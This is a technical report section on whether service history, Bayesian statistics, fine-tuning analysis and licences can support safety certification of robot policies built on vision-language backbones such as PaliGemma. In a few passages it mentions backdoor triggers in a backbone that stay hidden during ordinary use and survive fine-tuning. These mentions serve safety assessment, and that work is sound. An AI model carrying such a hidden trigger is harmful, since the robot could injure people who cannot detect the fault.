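*Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002) defines the aviation term "product service history" as a continuous period of operation in a known environment, with a record of each failure. Its value depends on version control, effective problem reporting, the software's stability, the relevance of the earlier environment, the actual error rate and the effect of any modifications. Ferrell and Ferrell wrote for DO-178B, but its successor, DO-178C, also allows the use of service history.

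Aviation developers have hardly used service history for software. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016), in *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*, found that certification projects were considering service experience only for hardware at level D, the lowest level with any requirements. When they turned the existing guidance into a decision chart, most branches ended with the applicant discarding the service history.

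### Thirty million hours without a dangerous failure

The number of hours needed follows from a short calculation. Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT).

If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of 3/T per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e⁻³, or about 5%. An assessor who has seen none in T hours can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher than about 3/T per hour.

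To show that a robot fails dangerously no more than once in ten million hours, its maker needs 30 million failure-free hours (3 × 10 million). A thousand robots running nonstop accumulate 8.76 million hours a year, so they would need about 3.4 years, or 15 years if each worked a single shift of about 2,000 hours a year. All of them would have to run the same version throughout.

*The Math Behind Proven in Use*, by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, derives the same 30 million hours for SIL 2 from the statistics behind IEC 61508. ISO 26262 requires fewer hours because it accepts 70% confidence. The table applies these rules to the same target of one dangerous failure in ten million hours.

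| Confidence | Dangerous failures seen | Hours needed | 1,000 robots running without pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (ISO 26262) | 0 | 12 million | 1.4 years |
| 95% (IEC 61508) | 0 | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 99% (IEC 61508) | 0 | 46 million | 5.3 years |
| 95% | 1 | 47 million | 5.4 years |

Many robots could meet an easier target, such as PL d's limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours. Three million hours without a dangerous failure would support that rate, and the thousand robots would log them in about four months. The IEC figure is stricter because it is set at the strict end of the SIL 2 range. A possible reason, suggested by Analog Devices, is that a single component should account for only a tenth of the failures allowed for the whole safety function.

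Mutuel and colleagues propose much shorter records for aircraft: a million flight hours at level A, 10,000 at level B, 100 at level C and one at level D. A million hours without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below about three per million hours, whereas a catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion hours. To make up for this, they also require a description of the product, with more detail at higher levels.

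A backbone would fit that description poorly. At levels A and B the product may perform only its intended function, so a model that can also caption photographs would not qualify. Even level D requires a description of how the outputs relate to the inputs, and nobody can provide one for the vectors π0 uses. The proposal is research, not FAA policy, but it illustrates that a short record must be supplemented with other knowledge of the product.

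### How many hours robots have run

Published figures for robot fleets mostly count machines, so their operating hours have to be estimated. The most figures are available for humanoid robots, but many of them may not run a vision-language-action model (VLA).

HumanoidMegaHub's *The Intelligence Platform for Humanoid Robotics* cites a market researcher's count of more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026. Shipments are a poor guide to use. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 but only a few thousand were working. Most of the rest had gone to buyers who wanted them for entertainment.

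Those few thousand robots could together exceed 30 million hours of operation in a year or two if they ran nonstop. But they come from different makers and run different software, so their hours don't add up to a record for any one version.

Individual fleets are much smaller. Agility Robotics, which has the longest commercial record in humanoids, had three robots at its main customer, according to its stock-market filing. They would need more than 1,100 years to reach 30 million hours. Amazon runs a 62-billion-parameter robot model on 500 robots, which would need almost seven years.

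The logistics company GXO plans to install up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). If GXO added all 1,000 steadily and ran them without stopping, they would accumulate about 17.5 million operating hours by the end of the fourth year.

One of the longest continuous runs on record is very short by comparison. Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) reports that a Figure 03 robot walked on a treadmill for nine days, attached to a power cable. Even if there were no dangerous failures, 216 hours of walking can only show that the rate is below about one in 72 hours. The company ran the test to find mechanical weaknesses, and walking on a treadmill reveals little about how a robot behaves around people.

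O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, describes a proposal by the robot maker AGIBOT to measure a fleet by multiplying the number of active robots by their autonomous hours and by their output compared with a person's. O'Shei points out that the hours a robot is switched on often include frequent operator interventions that the total doesn't show. An operator who takes over may have prevented an accident, so the maker can't count that hour as failure-free without checking.

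### Whether chat use says anything about a robot

PaliGemma's own history of use looks much larger than any robot fleet's, but it fails the standards' conditions one after another.

Download counts don't show how many hours a backbone has run. Analog Devices notes that hours are also a rough measure for software, because faults depend on the inputs and their order. So a million people asking about similar holiday photographs might test a backbone less thoroughly than one robot in a cluttered workshop.

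The conditions of use also differ. Mutuel and colleagues would have an applicant compare the product's configuration, interfaces, active functions and exchanged data in the old and new environments. A chat program and π0 differ on all four. Mutuel and colleagues do allow a claim limited to functions that both uses share, and both turn images into vectors. But chat users judge only the final answer, so their experience does not show whether the vectors were good enough to guide an arm.

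Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability always depends on the environment in which it is used. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is that would let results from one predict reliability in another. A backdoor is an extreme case of this dependence. If a blue mug triggers a harmful movement, the backbone could be used for captioning for years without anyone noticing the backdoor.

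Failure reports are perhaps the weakest part of the record. People who get a wrong caption usually try again or ignore it. Analog Devices lists unreported minor failures among the general problems with proven-in-use claims, along with software faults that disappear quickly and are hard to reproduce. Few complaints about PaliGemma could therefore mean that it makes few errors or that few people report them.

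Finally, robot training changes the parameters of π0's backbone, so they are no longer the ones people downloaded. Freezing the backbone would avoid this problem, but not the other three.

### What a useful robot log would contain

A robot maker could keep a much better record of its own fleet if it planned the record in advance. Mutuel and colleagues warn that service history collected as an afterthought is unlikely to contain what a certifier needs.

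*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a suitable log for a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car's next movement is safe. Each entry holds the software version, the sensor data behind the decision and the driving conditions. Someone then determines independently whether the monitor should have intervened. In the paper's made-up example, 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions include two needless interventions and two missed dangers.

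If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor would not know how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that without this detail, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can make dangerously optimistic claims.

This distinction is at least as important for robots. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure's humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. In the other 44%, they failed to finish a task such as folding towels, and the percentage doesn't show whether any of those failures could have hurt someone. A fleet with that failure rate would produce thousands of failures for an assessor to sort.

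Safeguards make the sorting harder. If a laser scanner stops the arm whenever a person approaches, a year without injuries may only show that the scanner works. The maker would have to record every stop and work out, probably in a simulator, what the policy would have done without it. Salako and Muhammad recommend this kind of reconstruction for cars but caution that the results depend on the simulator.

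### The limits of testing for very low failure rates

Even a perfect log gives less assurance about the future than people tend to expect. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a thousand failure-free hours give only even odds of another thousand. Even odds of a billion more would require a billion failure-free hours already observed.

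Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testing 10,000 copies at once would take around 114 years, on average, to produce one failure.

Correcting faults as they appear makes a system more reliable, but each further gain takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a military-style command and control system whose developers corrected faults this way. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The frequent faults appear early, and the rare ones that remain take longer and longer to find. A correction can also introduce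 a new fault, which only more failure-free running can rule out.

These results are decisive for the most critical aircraft functions, but robots often have easier targets. Butler and Finelli call rates below one failure in ten million hours "ultrareliability" and rates from there to one in a thousand hours "moderate". PL d is in the moderate range. Statistics alone therefore don't rule out proving a whole policy through use, if the robot maker can keep one version in service long enough and record what happens.

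Simulation could shorten the wait. Butler and Finelli show that testing becomes feasible when a system can run much faster than real time. π0 needs about 73 milliseconds of computing for each half second of motion, so one graphics card could process almost seven hours of robot operation per hour if the simulator took no time. At that rate, a thousand cards would complete 30 million simulated hours in about six months. But a simulator only contains the situations its designers put in, and a person or program must still judge whether each movement was safe.

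### Adding what the assessor already believes

The 3/T rule leaves out everything an assessor knows before the robots start work. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. Few people can honestly supply all those probabilities, and when the record contains few or no failures, a badly chosen prior can dominate the result.

Conservative Bayesian inference needs much less input from the assessor. In the version described in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor gives only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious goal ε. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

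After T hours without a dangerous failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at or below a required limit p is at least

θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)].

The formula assumes that a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and that a system that misses the goal is only just worse than the limit, where it is hardest to detect. As T grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks faster than the first, and confidence rises. For 95% confidence, the hours needed are

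T = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Take the limit of one dangerous failure in ten million hours again, and a goal ten times better, one in 100 million.

| Confidence beforehand that the robot meets the goal | Failure-free hours needed | 1,000 robots running without pause |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.3 million | 11 months |
| 50% | 33 million | 3.7 years |
| 10% | 57 million | 6.5 years |

An assessor who is already 90% confident that the rate is low enough saves almost three quarters of the 30 million hours. One who starts below about 56% needs more hours than under the 3/T rule. In the Bayesian method, 95% confidence is the probability that the rate is low enough, while in the 3/T rule it describes how unlikely a clean record would be if the rate were too high.

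Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. To show that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the standard method requires 275 million miles without a death. Their method requires 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident of that.

After a failure, the method can require many more miles than a common prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. In one example with a single death, it requires 3.9 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion under the common prior.

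It also shows that a safety record from one place may count for little in another. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city. If the assessor is 99% confident that it will be no less safe in a second city, the car needs another 19 million miles there. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than it needed in the first city, because the assessor no longer has direct grounds for believing that the car meets the goal.

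If confidence in the transfer is no greater than the original doubt about the goal (10% in this example), the guaranteed confidence is zero, however many miles the car has driven in the first city. Moving from captioning photographs to controlling a robot arm could well be such a case. Nobody has a good basis for believing that PaliGemma is at least as safe in a robot as on a website, or even for defining what would count as a dangerous failure on the website for that comparison.

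### Where prior confidence could come from

Prior confidence in conventional software often comes from its development record. An assessor who has examined a short, carefully verified shutdown program may reasonably believe that it has no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules out that belief for self-driving software because it relies on imperfect machine learning, and the same reasoning applies to a VLA. A robot maker also lacks Google's development records, so it needs another basis for prior confidence.

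The developer's reputation is weak evidence that a backbone is safe. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successful models from the same company would give 11/12, or about 92%. That could be enough for the first row of the table only if "success" meant a dangerous failure rate below one in 100 million hours in a robot, and no backbone has a record of achieving that. The earlier products would also have to be similar to the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

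Black-box tests of the finished policy can supply some confidence, but they require a lot of computation at this level. By the reasoning behind the 3/T rule, it takes about 230 million failure-free hours to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100 million hours. Even at the optimistic speed above, a thousand graphics cards would need almost four years to simulate those hours, and this would save the fleet only about 22 million hours of real operation.

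The most convincing source of confidence that Zhao and colleagues suggest is a simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by established methods. On a robot, this could be a scanner that cuts power when someone comes too close. If someone could be injured only when the policy and the scanner failed together, an assessor might be 90% confident in the robot while knowing nothing about how Google trained PaliGemma. The fleet's hours without injury would then be much stronger evidence, but the assessor's confidence would come from the scanner and would be much the same with any other backbone.

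## How fine-tuning and new upstream versions change the component

Any evidence about PaliGemma, whether from Google's records or from years of use, applies to the file Google published. Robot training usually changes the parameters in that file, and the companies that supply backbones keep releasing new ones. A robot maker who wants a certifier to keep accepting a backbone has to deal with both changes.

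### What each training method does to the downloaded file

Training moves each parameter θ in small steps that reduce an error, called the loss, L:

θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ.

The derivative, or gradient, measures how the loss changes with θ, and η sets the step size. Developers decide how fine-tuning changes the backbone by choosing which of its parameters to update and which losses to minimize.

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter using robot data, and co-fine-tuning does the same with web examples mixed in. Both produce a file with the same layout as the downloaded one but different values for almost every parameter.

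Low-rank adapters, often called LoRA, leave the downloaded matrices alone and add small trainable ones beside them. A layer that used to multiply by W now multiplies by

W + (α/r) · BA,

where α is a fixed scale and B and A are thin matrices that share a small inner dimension r, the rank. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026), a study of robotic endoscopy, adapts the language layers of π0's backbone with a rank of 16. For one of Gemma's matrices of 2,048 by 16,384 numbers, such an adapter has 16 × (2,048 + 16,384) = 294,912 parameters, less than 1% of the original's 33.6 million. An inspector can confirm that the downloaded file is intact, but the robot computes with the sum, so evidence about W alone doesn't cover it. Developers can also add BA into W permanently, and then the robot contains only the sum.

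When the backbone is frozen, fine-tuning changes only the action head, so the backbone gives the same output for the same input as it did when it was downloaded.

Knowledge insulation is easy to confuse with freezing. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, introduced it at Physical Intelligence because a new action expert starts from random parameters, and its early gradients can damage the backbone. Their method uses two losses. A motion loss trains the action expert, while a token loss trains the backbone to write the same motions as FAST tokens and to answer questions from web data. The action expert still reads the backbone's keys and values, but training treats them as constants. *FineART* (2026) derives the result:

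∂L_motion / ∂θ_backbone = 0.

The token loss still changes the backbone, so an assessor would be wrong to read "insulated" as "unchanged". Driess and colleagues consider the block sensible only if the backbone also learns to predict motions directly. *LabVLA* (2026), a policy for laboratory robots built on Qwen3-VL-4B, follows the same pattern.

| Method | What changes | Does the downloaded backbone survive? |
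|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All parameters | No |
| Co-fine-tuning | All parameters | No |
| Low-rank adapters | Small added matrices | As a file, but the robot computes something else |
| Frozen backbone | The action head only | Yes |
| Knowledge insulation | The action head, and the backbone through the token loss | No |

Only freezing clearly preserves the component that earlier evidence describes, and EASA's route for previously developed models apparently excludes modified ones.

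### How much performance freezing costs

The best-known early comparison of fine-tuning methods is in *OpenVLA* (2024), which fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter policy for new tasks on a real Franka arm and tested each method 33 times.

| What the researchers trained | Parameters trained | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7,188 million | 69.7% |
| Low-rank adapters (rank 32) | 98 million | 68.2% |
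| Vision encoder, token embeddings and last layer | 914 million | 62.1% |
| Everything except the vision encoder | 6,760 million | 47.0% |
| Last layer and token embeddings | 465 million | 30.3% |

The standard errors are 6 to 8 points, so the test can't show whether adapters and full fine-tuning perform differently. The 23-point loss from freezing the vision encoder is probably real, and it isn't caused by having too few trainable parameters, because the third method trained far fewer and did better. The policy had been trained on robot data before this test, so even the frozen encoder differed from the one its developers had downloaded.

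Zhang and colleagues ran a stricter test in 2026, starting from vision-language models with no robot training. The table gives success rates on the simulated SimplerEnv tasks.

| Backbone | Everything trained | Vision encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 55.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 56.3% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, encoder first trained on robot motions | 59.4% | 45.7% |

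PaliGemma's performance fell the most. On Calvin, where a robot attempts five tasks in a row, the average number it completed dropped from 3.5 to 0.5. Freezing the word embeddings, by contrast, made little difference to any model.

The last row helps to explain the loss. Before building the policy, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B to write robot motions as FAST tokens, using photographs of real robots. The later frozen policy gained 18 points when they let the vision encoder learn during this stage, but 0.4 points when they kept it fixed. An encoder trained on web images apparently lacks details that a robot needs, and the difference between real and simulated images can't fully explain the loss. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) likewise reports that a policy with a frozen encoder scored 38% to 49% lower on its measure of how well a model's features match robot movements.

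Driess and colleagues froze the whole backbone and trained only the new parts. The resulting policy scored 0% at folding shirts.

Some policies do work with a frozen backbone. *VLA-Adapter* (2025) describes one, and attributes OpenVLA-OFT's failure with a frozen backbone to the placeholder tokens it uses to produce motions. Those tokens start at zero and stay untrained when the backbone is frozen, while VLA-Adapter uses trainable tokens. The very large backbone that did best in the phone-charger trials was also frozen.

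### What robot training takes away

Letting the backbone change has a different drawback. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) tested PaliGemma and two policies derived from it on questions about images. One was π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs its motions as FAST tokens.

| Questions about | PaliGemma | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General photographs (VQAv2) | 53.8% | 9.9% | 8.2% |
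| The state of an object | 44.4% | 15.5% | 8.8% |
| Spatial relations | 21.7% | 5.7% | 0% |
| An object's attributes | 32.4% | 3.8% | 0% |

Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *TwinBrainVLA*, found an even steeper fall. After robot training, Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, which tests whether a model can identify the objects in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score near zero means the model has stopped giving usable answers, though it may still recognize the objects. Similarly, when asked to describe a scene, π0.5 could produce relevant words such as "Kitchen pan" but not a coherent sentence.

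There is some evidence that vision itself deteriorates. *VLA-GSE* (2026) cites work that found severe forgetting in OpenVLA's image encoders, especially DINOv2. According to *MAPS* (2025), depth maps made from the damaged encoder lose detail and become nearly uniform. The action head can't make up for such a loss. In π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, it has access to the scene only through what the backbone passes on, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out.

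Robot training undermines one of the more practical ways to test a backbone, which is to ask it about chosen scenes and check the answers. Answers collected before training come from a network that the robot won't contain, and after training the network can barely answer. Its faults may still remain, since planted triggers have survived fine-tuning in some experiments.

Mixing in web data has limited benefit. Yu, Lian and colleagues used equal amounts of robot data and general image questions, and the scores still fell sharply. *Actions as Language* (2025) notes that finding a good mixture takes a lot of compute, because every trial means training a model with billions of parameters.

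Knowledge insulation produces better robot behavior. When Driess and colleagues instructed π0 to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of trash instead, while the insulated policy followed the instruction. On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to perform about as well. The extra loss adds about 20% to the computation, but the insulated policy learns fast enough to need less computation overall. The advantage was less clear on DROID tasks, where the insulated policy scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09.

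Aissi and colleagues tried to repair the damage afterwards. They took the difference between PaliGemma's and π0.5's parameters, split it into separate directions in each layer, and learned how much of each direction to keep. The merged model scored 48.7% on VQAv2 and did about as well as π0.5 on simulated robot tasks. But a certifier would be assessing a third network, which neither Google nor Physical Intelligence has tested.

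### Whether the credit is worth the loss

In these experiments, freezing only the vision encoder lowered performance by 21 to 42 percentage points in simulation and by about 23 on a real arm. Training the encoder on robot motions before freezing it reduced the drop to about 14 points, but that training also changes the downloaded model.

*TwinBrainVLA* avoids the choice between freezing and fine-tuning the backbone by running two copies of it. One stays frozen, and the other trains on robot data while reading the frozen copy's keys and values at every layer. Compared with a single trainable copy, this raised average success on SimplerEnv from 52.5% to 58.4% with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 55.2% to about 65% with Qwen3-VL-4B. The robot needs enough memory and computing power for both copies. It would then contain an identifiable, unmodified backbone, but the action head takes its input from the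 modified one.

A developer who froze the backbone to keep certification credit for it would therefore lose a lot of performance or need a second copy. That is not worth doing today, because certifiers have no specification for the backbone and so can give it little credit. Freezing does have a more modest benefit. If researchers find a fault in a public backbone, or an adversarial patch that fools it, a robot maker with an exact copy knows that the finding applies to its robots.

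### Which backbones two policy families have used

Even a developer who never modifies the backbone has to deal with new upstream versions. The dates for Physical Intelligence's models come from the company's list of releases.

| Date | Policy | Backbone |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | π0 | PaliGemma |
| April 2025 | π0.5 | PaliGemma |
| November 2025 | π*0.6 | Gemma 3 4B |
| April 2026 | π0.7 | Gemma 3 4B, with BAGEL for goal images |
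| October 2026 | Hosted models | Not named in the announcement |
| June 2025 | GR00T N1.5 | NVIDIA's Eagle |
| In use by October 2026 | GR00T N1.7 | Cosmos-Reason2-2B, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-2B |
| November 2026 | GR00T 2 | Part of a new design that also predicts images |

Physical Intelligence replaced PaliGemma after about a year. The component may also change while the backbone keeps the same name. π*0.6 and π0.7 both combine Gemma 3 4B with an action expert of 860 million parameters, yet they behave differently. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company considers the training recipe more important than the architecture.

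These changes reach working robots. In a February 2026 post by Physical Intelligence, a partner that packs online orders described considerable improvements at customer sites from π0 to π0.6. Those improvements gave it good reason to upgrade, but each upgrade restarts the record of safe operation. A new named version has come out about every six months, while a thousand robots running nonstop would need about 3.4 years on one version to support a claim of at most one dangerous failure in ten million hours.

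### Why change-impact analysis breaks down

After modifying a program, engineers normally use change-impact analysis to keep most of their old evidence. They list what changed, trace everything in the program that depends on it, and repeat the tests for the requirements those parts serve. The rest of the evidence remains valid because it covers parts that don't depend on the change.

Suppose an engineer lowers the limit in a speed monitor from 250 to 200 millimetres per second. One line of code reads that number. The engineer repeats the speed-limit tests and can show that the emergency-stop code never uses that number.

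The same procedure applied to a neural network marks nearly everything as affected. Changing a parameter in the first layer alters the vectors that all later layers process, so it can affect how the robot recognises any object and how it makes any movement.

An engineer might argue instead that a small change to the parameters must have a small effect. That is true within one layer. If training changes a matrix W by ΔW, the layer's output for an input h moves by at most

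‖ΔW‖ · ‖h‖.

But later layers can magnify the difference, so a limit for the whole network has the same problems as a limit on its response to small changes in the image. In a policy that picks its motions from a fixed list, for example, "left" might score 2.00 and "right" 1.99, and a shift of 0.02 would send the arm right instead of left. The consequences then accumulate, because a gripper that misses a mug by a centimetre may knock it over, and the next camera image shows a scene the old version never had to handle.

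Aissi and colleagues moved π0-FAST's parameters one tenth of the way back towards PaliGemma's, and success on three groups of LIBERO tasks fell from 70%, 82% and 88% to 5%, 13% and 17%. Halfway back, the robot completed no tasks. But when they chose separately how much of the change to keep in each direction, the merged policy still achieved 61%, 73% and 80%. The size of a change is evidently a poor predictor of its effect, and they had to optimise against examples of text and robot motion to find the harmless directions.

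The *OpenVLA* experiments on compression also complicate impact analysis, because an engineer who looked only at rounding errors would have expected the 4-bit version to do worse than the 8-bit one. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits left success almost unchanged, at 71.9% compared with 71.3%, while the more precise 8-bit version scored only 58.1%. The 8-bit version ran more slowly on the test computer, producing 1.2 motions a second for a robot whose training recordings had five.

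Replacing a single part is no simpler. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) describes swapping only the vision encoder in finished policies such as π0.5 and SmolVLA. Each new encoder required 2,000 steps of training for the connecting projector before it could be evaluated, and the best encoder for one backbone was not reliably the best for another.

### Withdrawn models and silent updates

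A supplier can stop offering a model at any time, and a robot maker that uses a hosted model then loses the component. A robot maker with its own copy of an open-weight backbone can keep using it if the licence allows, but there may be nobody left to investigate new faults.

A hosted model can also change while its web address stays the same. Most of the early applications Physical Intelligence presented for its service ran on the company's computers. A customer's fine-tuned model depends on the base model, so when a new base model replaces the old one, the customer has to repeat the fine-tuning and test the result. One early customer, Almond, spent four days on rounds of training and testing to get a policy for its own robot that could remove rough edges from parts.

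The minimum remedy is to pin the exact version with a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. The robot maker records the hash of the version it tested. At start-up, the robot recomputes the hash from its installed copy and does not move if the two differ.

The hash has to cover the adapters, the action head, the tokenizer, the image-resizing code and the scaling of joint commands as well as the backbone, because changing any of them can change the robot's motion even if the backbone stays the same. The maker should also store copies of these files, since a hash can't restore one that the supplier has deleted.

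The customer of a hosted model can't compute the hash and has to trust the provider's. A contract could require the provider to keep a named version running and to announce changes. As a check, the customer could send the same few hundred images every morning and compare the motions returned. This would expose many updates but would miss any that affect only scenes outside that set.

### Testing a new version against the old one

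Regression testing reruns old tests on a new version to check whether anything has stopped working. If a certifier has accepted a policy and the new version passes the same tests, the maker might ask for the acceptance to carry over.

Average scores are poor evidence of how a new upstream version changes the component. The table shows how SimplerEnv success rates changed when researchers replaced a backbone with a newer model from the same family and kept the training method the same. The PaliGemma figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the Qwen figures from Yu, Lian and colleagues.

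| Task | PaliGemma | PaliGemma 2 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a spoon | 75.0% | 79.2% | 74.9% | 87.5% |
| Move a carrot | 50.0% | 75.0% | 44.7% | 50.0% |
| Stack cubes | 4.2% | 0% | 9.3% | 29.2% |
| Move an eggplant | 91.7% | 75.0% | 81.2% | 54.2% |
| Average | 55.3% | 57.3% | 52.5% | 55.2% |

Both upgrades raised the average by two or three points but lowered the score on the eggplant task, by 17 and 27 points. Zhang and colleagues made only 24 attempts per task, so their drop from 22 successes to 18 could be due to chance. They also tested the same two Qwen models, and in their tests the newer one did slightly better with the eggplant. The effect of an upgrade on a task may therefore depend as much on the robot training as on the backbone.

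A certifier would want to know how many cases flipped from success to failure between versions. If the old version succeeds in a fraction *a* of cases and the new one in a fraction *b* of the same cases, the fraction that flipped is at least *a* − *b* (or zero if *b* is larger) and at most the smaller of *a* and 1 − *b*. For PaliGemma's averages, that range is 0 to 42.7%. The average could therefore rise by two points despite many new failures, which only a case-by-case comparison would reveal.

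Chance complicates that comparison because policies like π0 start each motion from random noise. Suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time on every task, independently on each run. Between two runs of the same version, 0.95 × 0.05, or about 4.8%, of cases would go from success to failure. Testers need to run the old version against itself first, or give both versions the same noise, before attributing such changes to the upgrade.

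To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 previously safe cases has become dangerous, testers need to check about 3,000 such cases and find no dangerous ones. They have to score force, speed and distance as well as task success.

Regression testing can be good evidence when the change is narrow and the robot does a short list of tasks in a fenced cell, since the old test cases then cover most of what the robot will meet. It is much weaker evidence for a new backbone, because the old tests concentrate on the old version's known weaknesses, and the new model was trained on different web data and may have faults that nobody has thought to test for. A robot maker who moved from PaliGemma to Gemma 3 should expect to repeat the full acceptance tests and add new ones, starting where results changed between the two versions.

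## Licence terms and the documentation owed along the supply chain

Each backbone comes with a licence that sets the owner's conditions for copying, modifying and using it, so a robot maker that changes backbones also changes the terms it must follow. For a free download, the licence is usually the only agreement between the robot maker and the model's developer. It may forbid the maker's intended use, and it rarely requires the developer to provide any safety evidence.

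Legislation can require developers to provide more. The European Union requires developers of general-purpose AI models to give documentation to the companies that build on those models, but in July 2026 it exempted AI in machinery from a stronger rule that requires suppliers to cooperate.

### Llama's ban on operating heavy machinery

The licence terms that conflict most clearly with use in robots are those for Llama, a family of models from the US company Meta. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm, including the operation of "transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* contains the same clause.

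OpenVLA's backbone, Prismatic-7B, contains Llama 2. OpenVLA's developers released their code under the permissive MIT licence but warn that the trained model remains subject to Llama's licence. That licence also applies to UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT because they descend from the same backbone.

The clause does not define heavy machinery. The Franka arm used in many OpenVLA experiments weighs about 18 kilograms and lifts 3 kilograms, so tabletop research with it probably doesn't break the rule. Work with a wheel loader clearly would, and a cautious lawyer would say the same of work with a factory arm that lifts 200 kilograms. The maker's own hazard analysis would list ways the arm could kill someone, which would weaken any argument that a fence removes the risk of bodily harm.

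It is hard to predict whether Meta would object. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforce such policies. But Llama's licence lets Meta end the agreement after a breach, and the user must then delete the model. A company with a thousand robots in customers' factories should not rely on Meta to overlook the clause.

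Meta's licences for Llama 4 and for the versions of Llama 3.2 that process images grant no rights to companies whose main place of business is in the EU. The exclusion does not cover end users of finished products, so a German factory could buy a robot containing Llama 4 from an American maker but not from a German one.

### Terms for Gemma, Qwen and NVIDIA's models

Google released PaliGemma and Gemma 3 under its own Gemma terms. Their list of prohibited uses covers dangerous and illegal activities but does not mention heavy machinery. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must include Google's restrictions in their agreement with the recipient. π0 is a derivative of PaliGemma, so a company that sells robots containing π0 must include them in its contracts with customers. Google also reserves the right to restrict uses that it believes break the terms.

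Alibaba's licence terms vary by model version and size. It released Qwen3-VL under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that allows commercial use and has no list of forbidden applications. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL came with a research licence that excludes commercial use, but the 7-billion-parameter model came under Apache 2.0. A team that developed a prototype on the smaller model would need to get Alibaba's permission or switch to a different backbone before selling the product.

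NVIDIA's Open Model License, which NVIDIA has used for its Cosmos models, allows commercial use but ends automatically if the user disables a safety guardrail without a suitable replacement. That could matter to a robot maker, because training a model to control a robot can erase much of what it learned earlier, possibly including its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

These licences supply the models "as is", without any warranty that they are fit for a particular purpose. Llama's licence also requires users to compensate Meta for third-party claims arising from their use of the model, which could include a claim by an injured worker. Such disclaimers are normal for free software and don't show that a model is dangerous, but they mean the licence can't take the place of a safety manual.

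A licence check, such as the one in EASA's draft guidance, should cover every model the policy derives from, because a permissive licence on the finished policy does not cancel stricter terms on any of those models.

### Proposed limits on Chinese models

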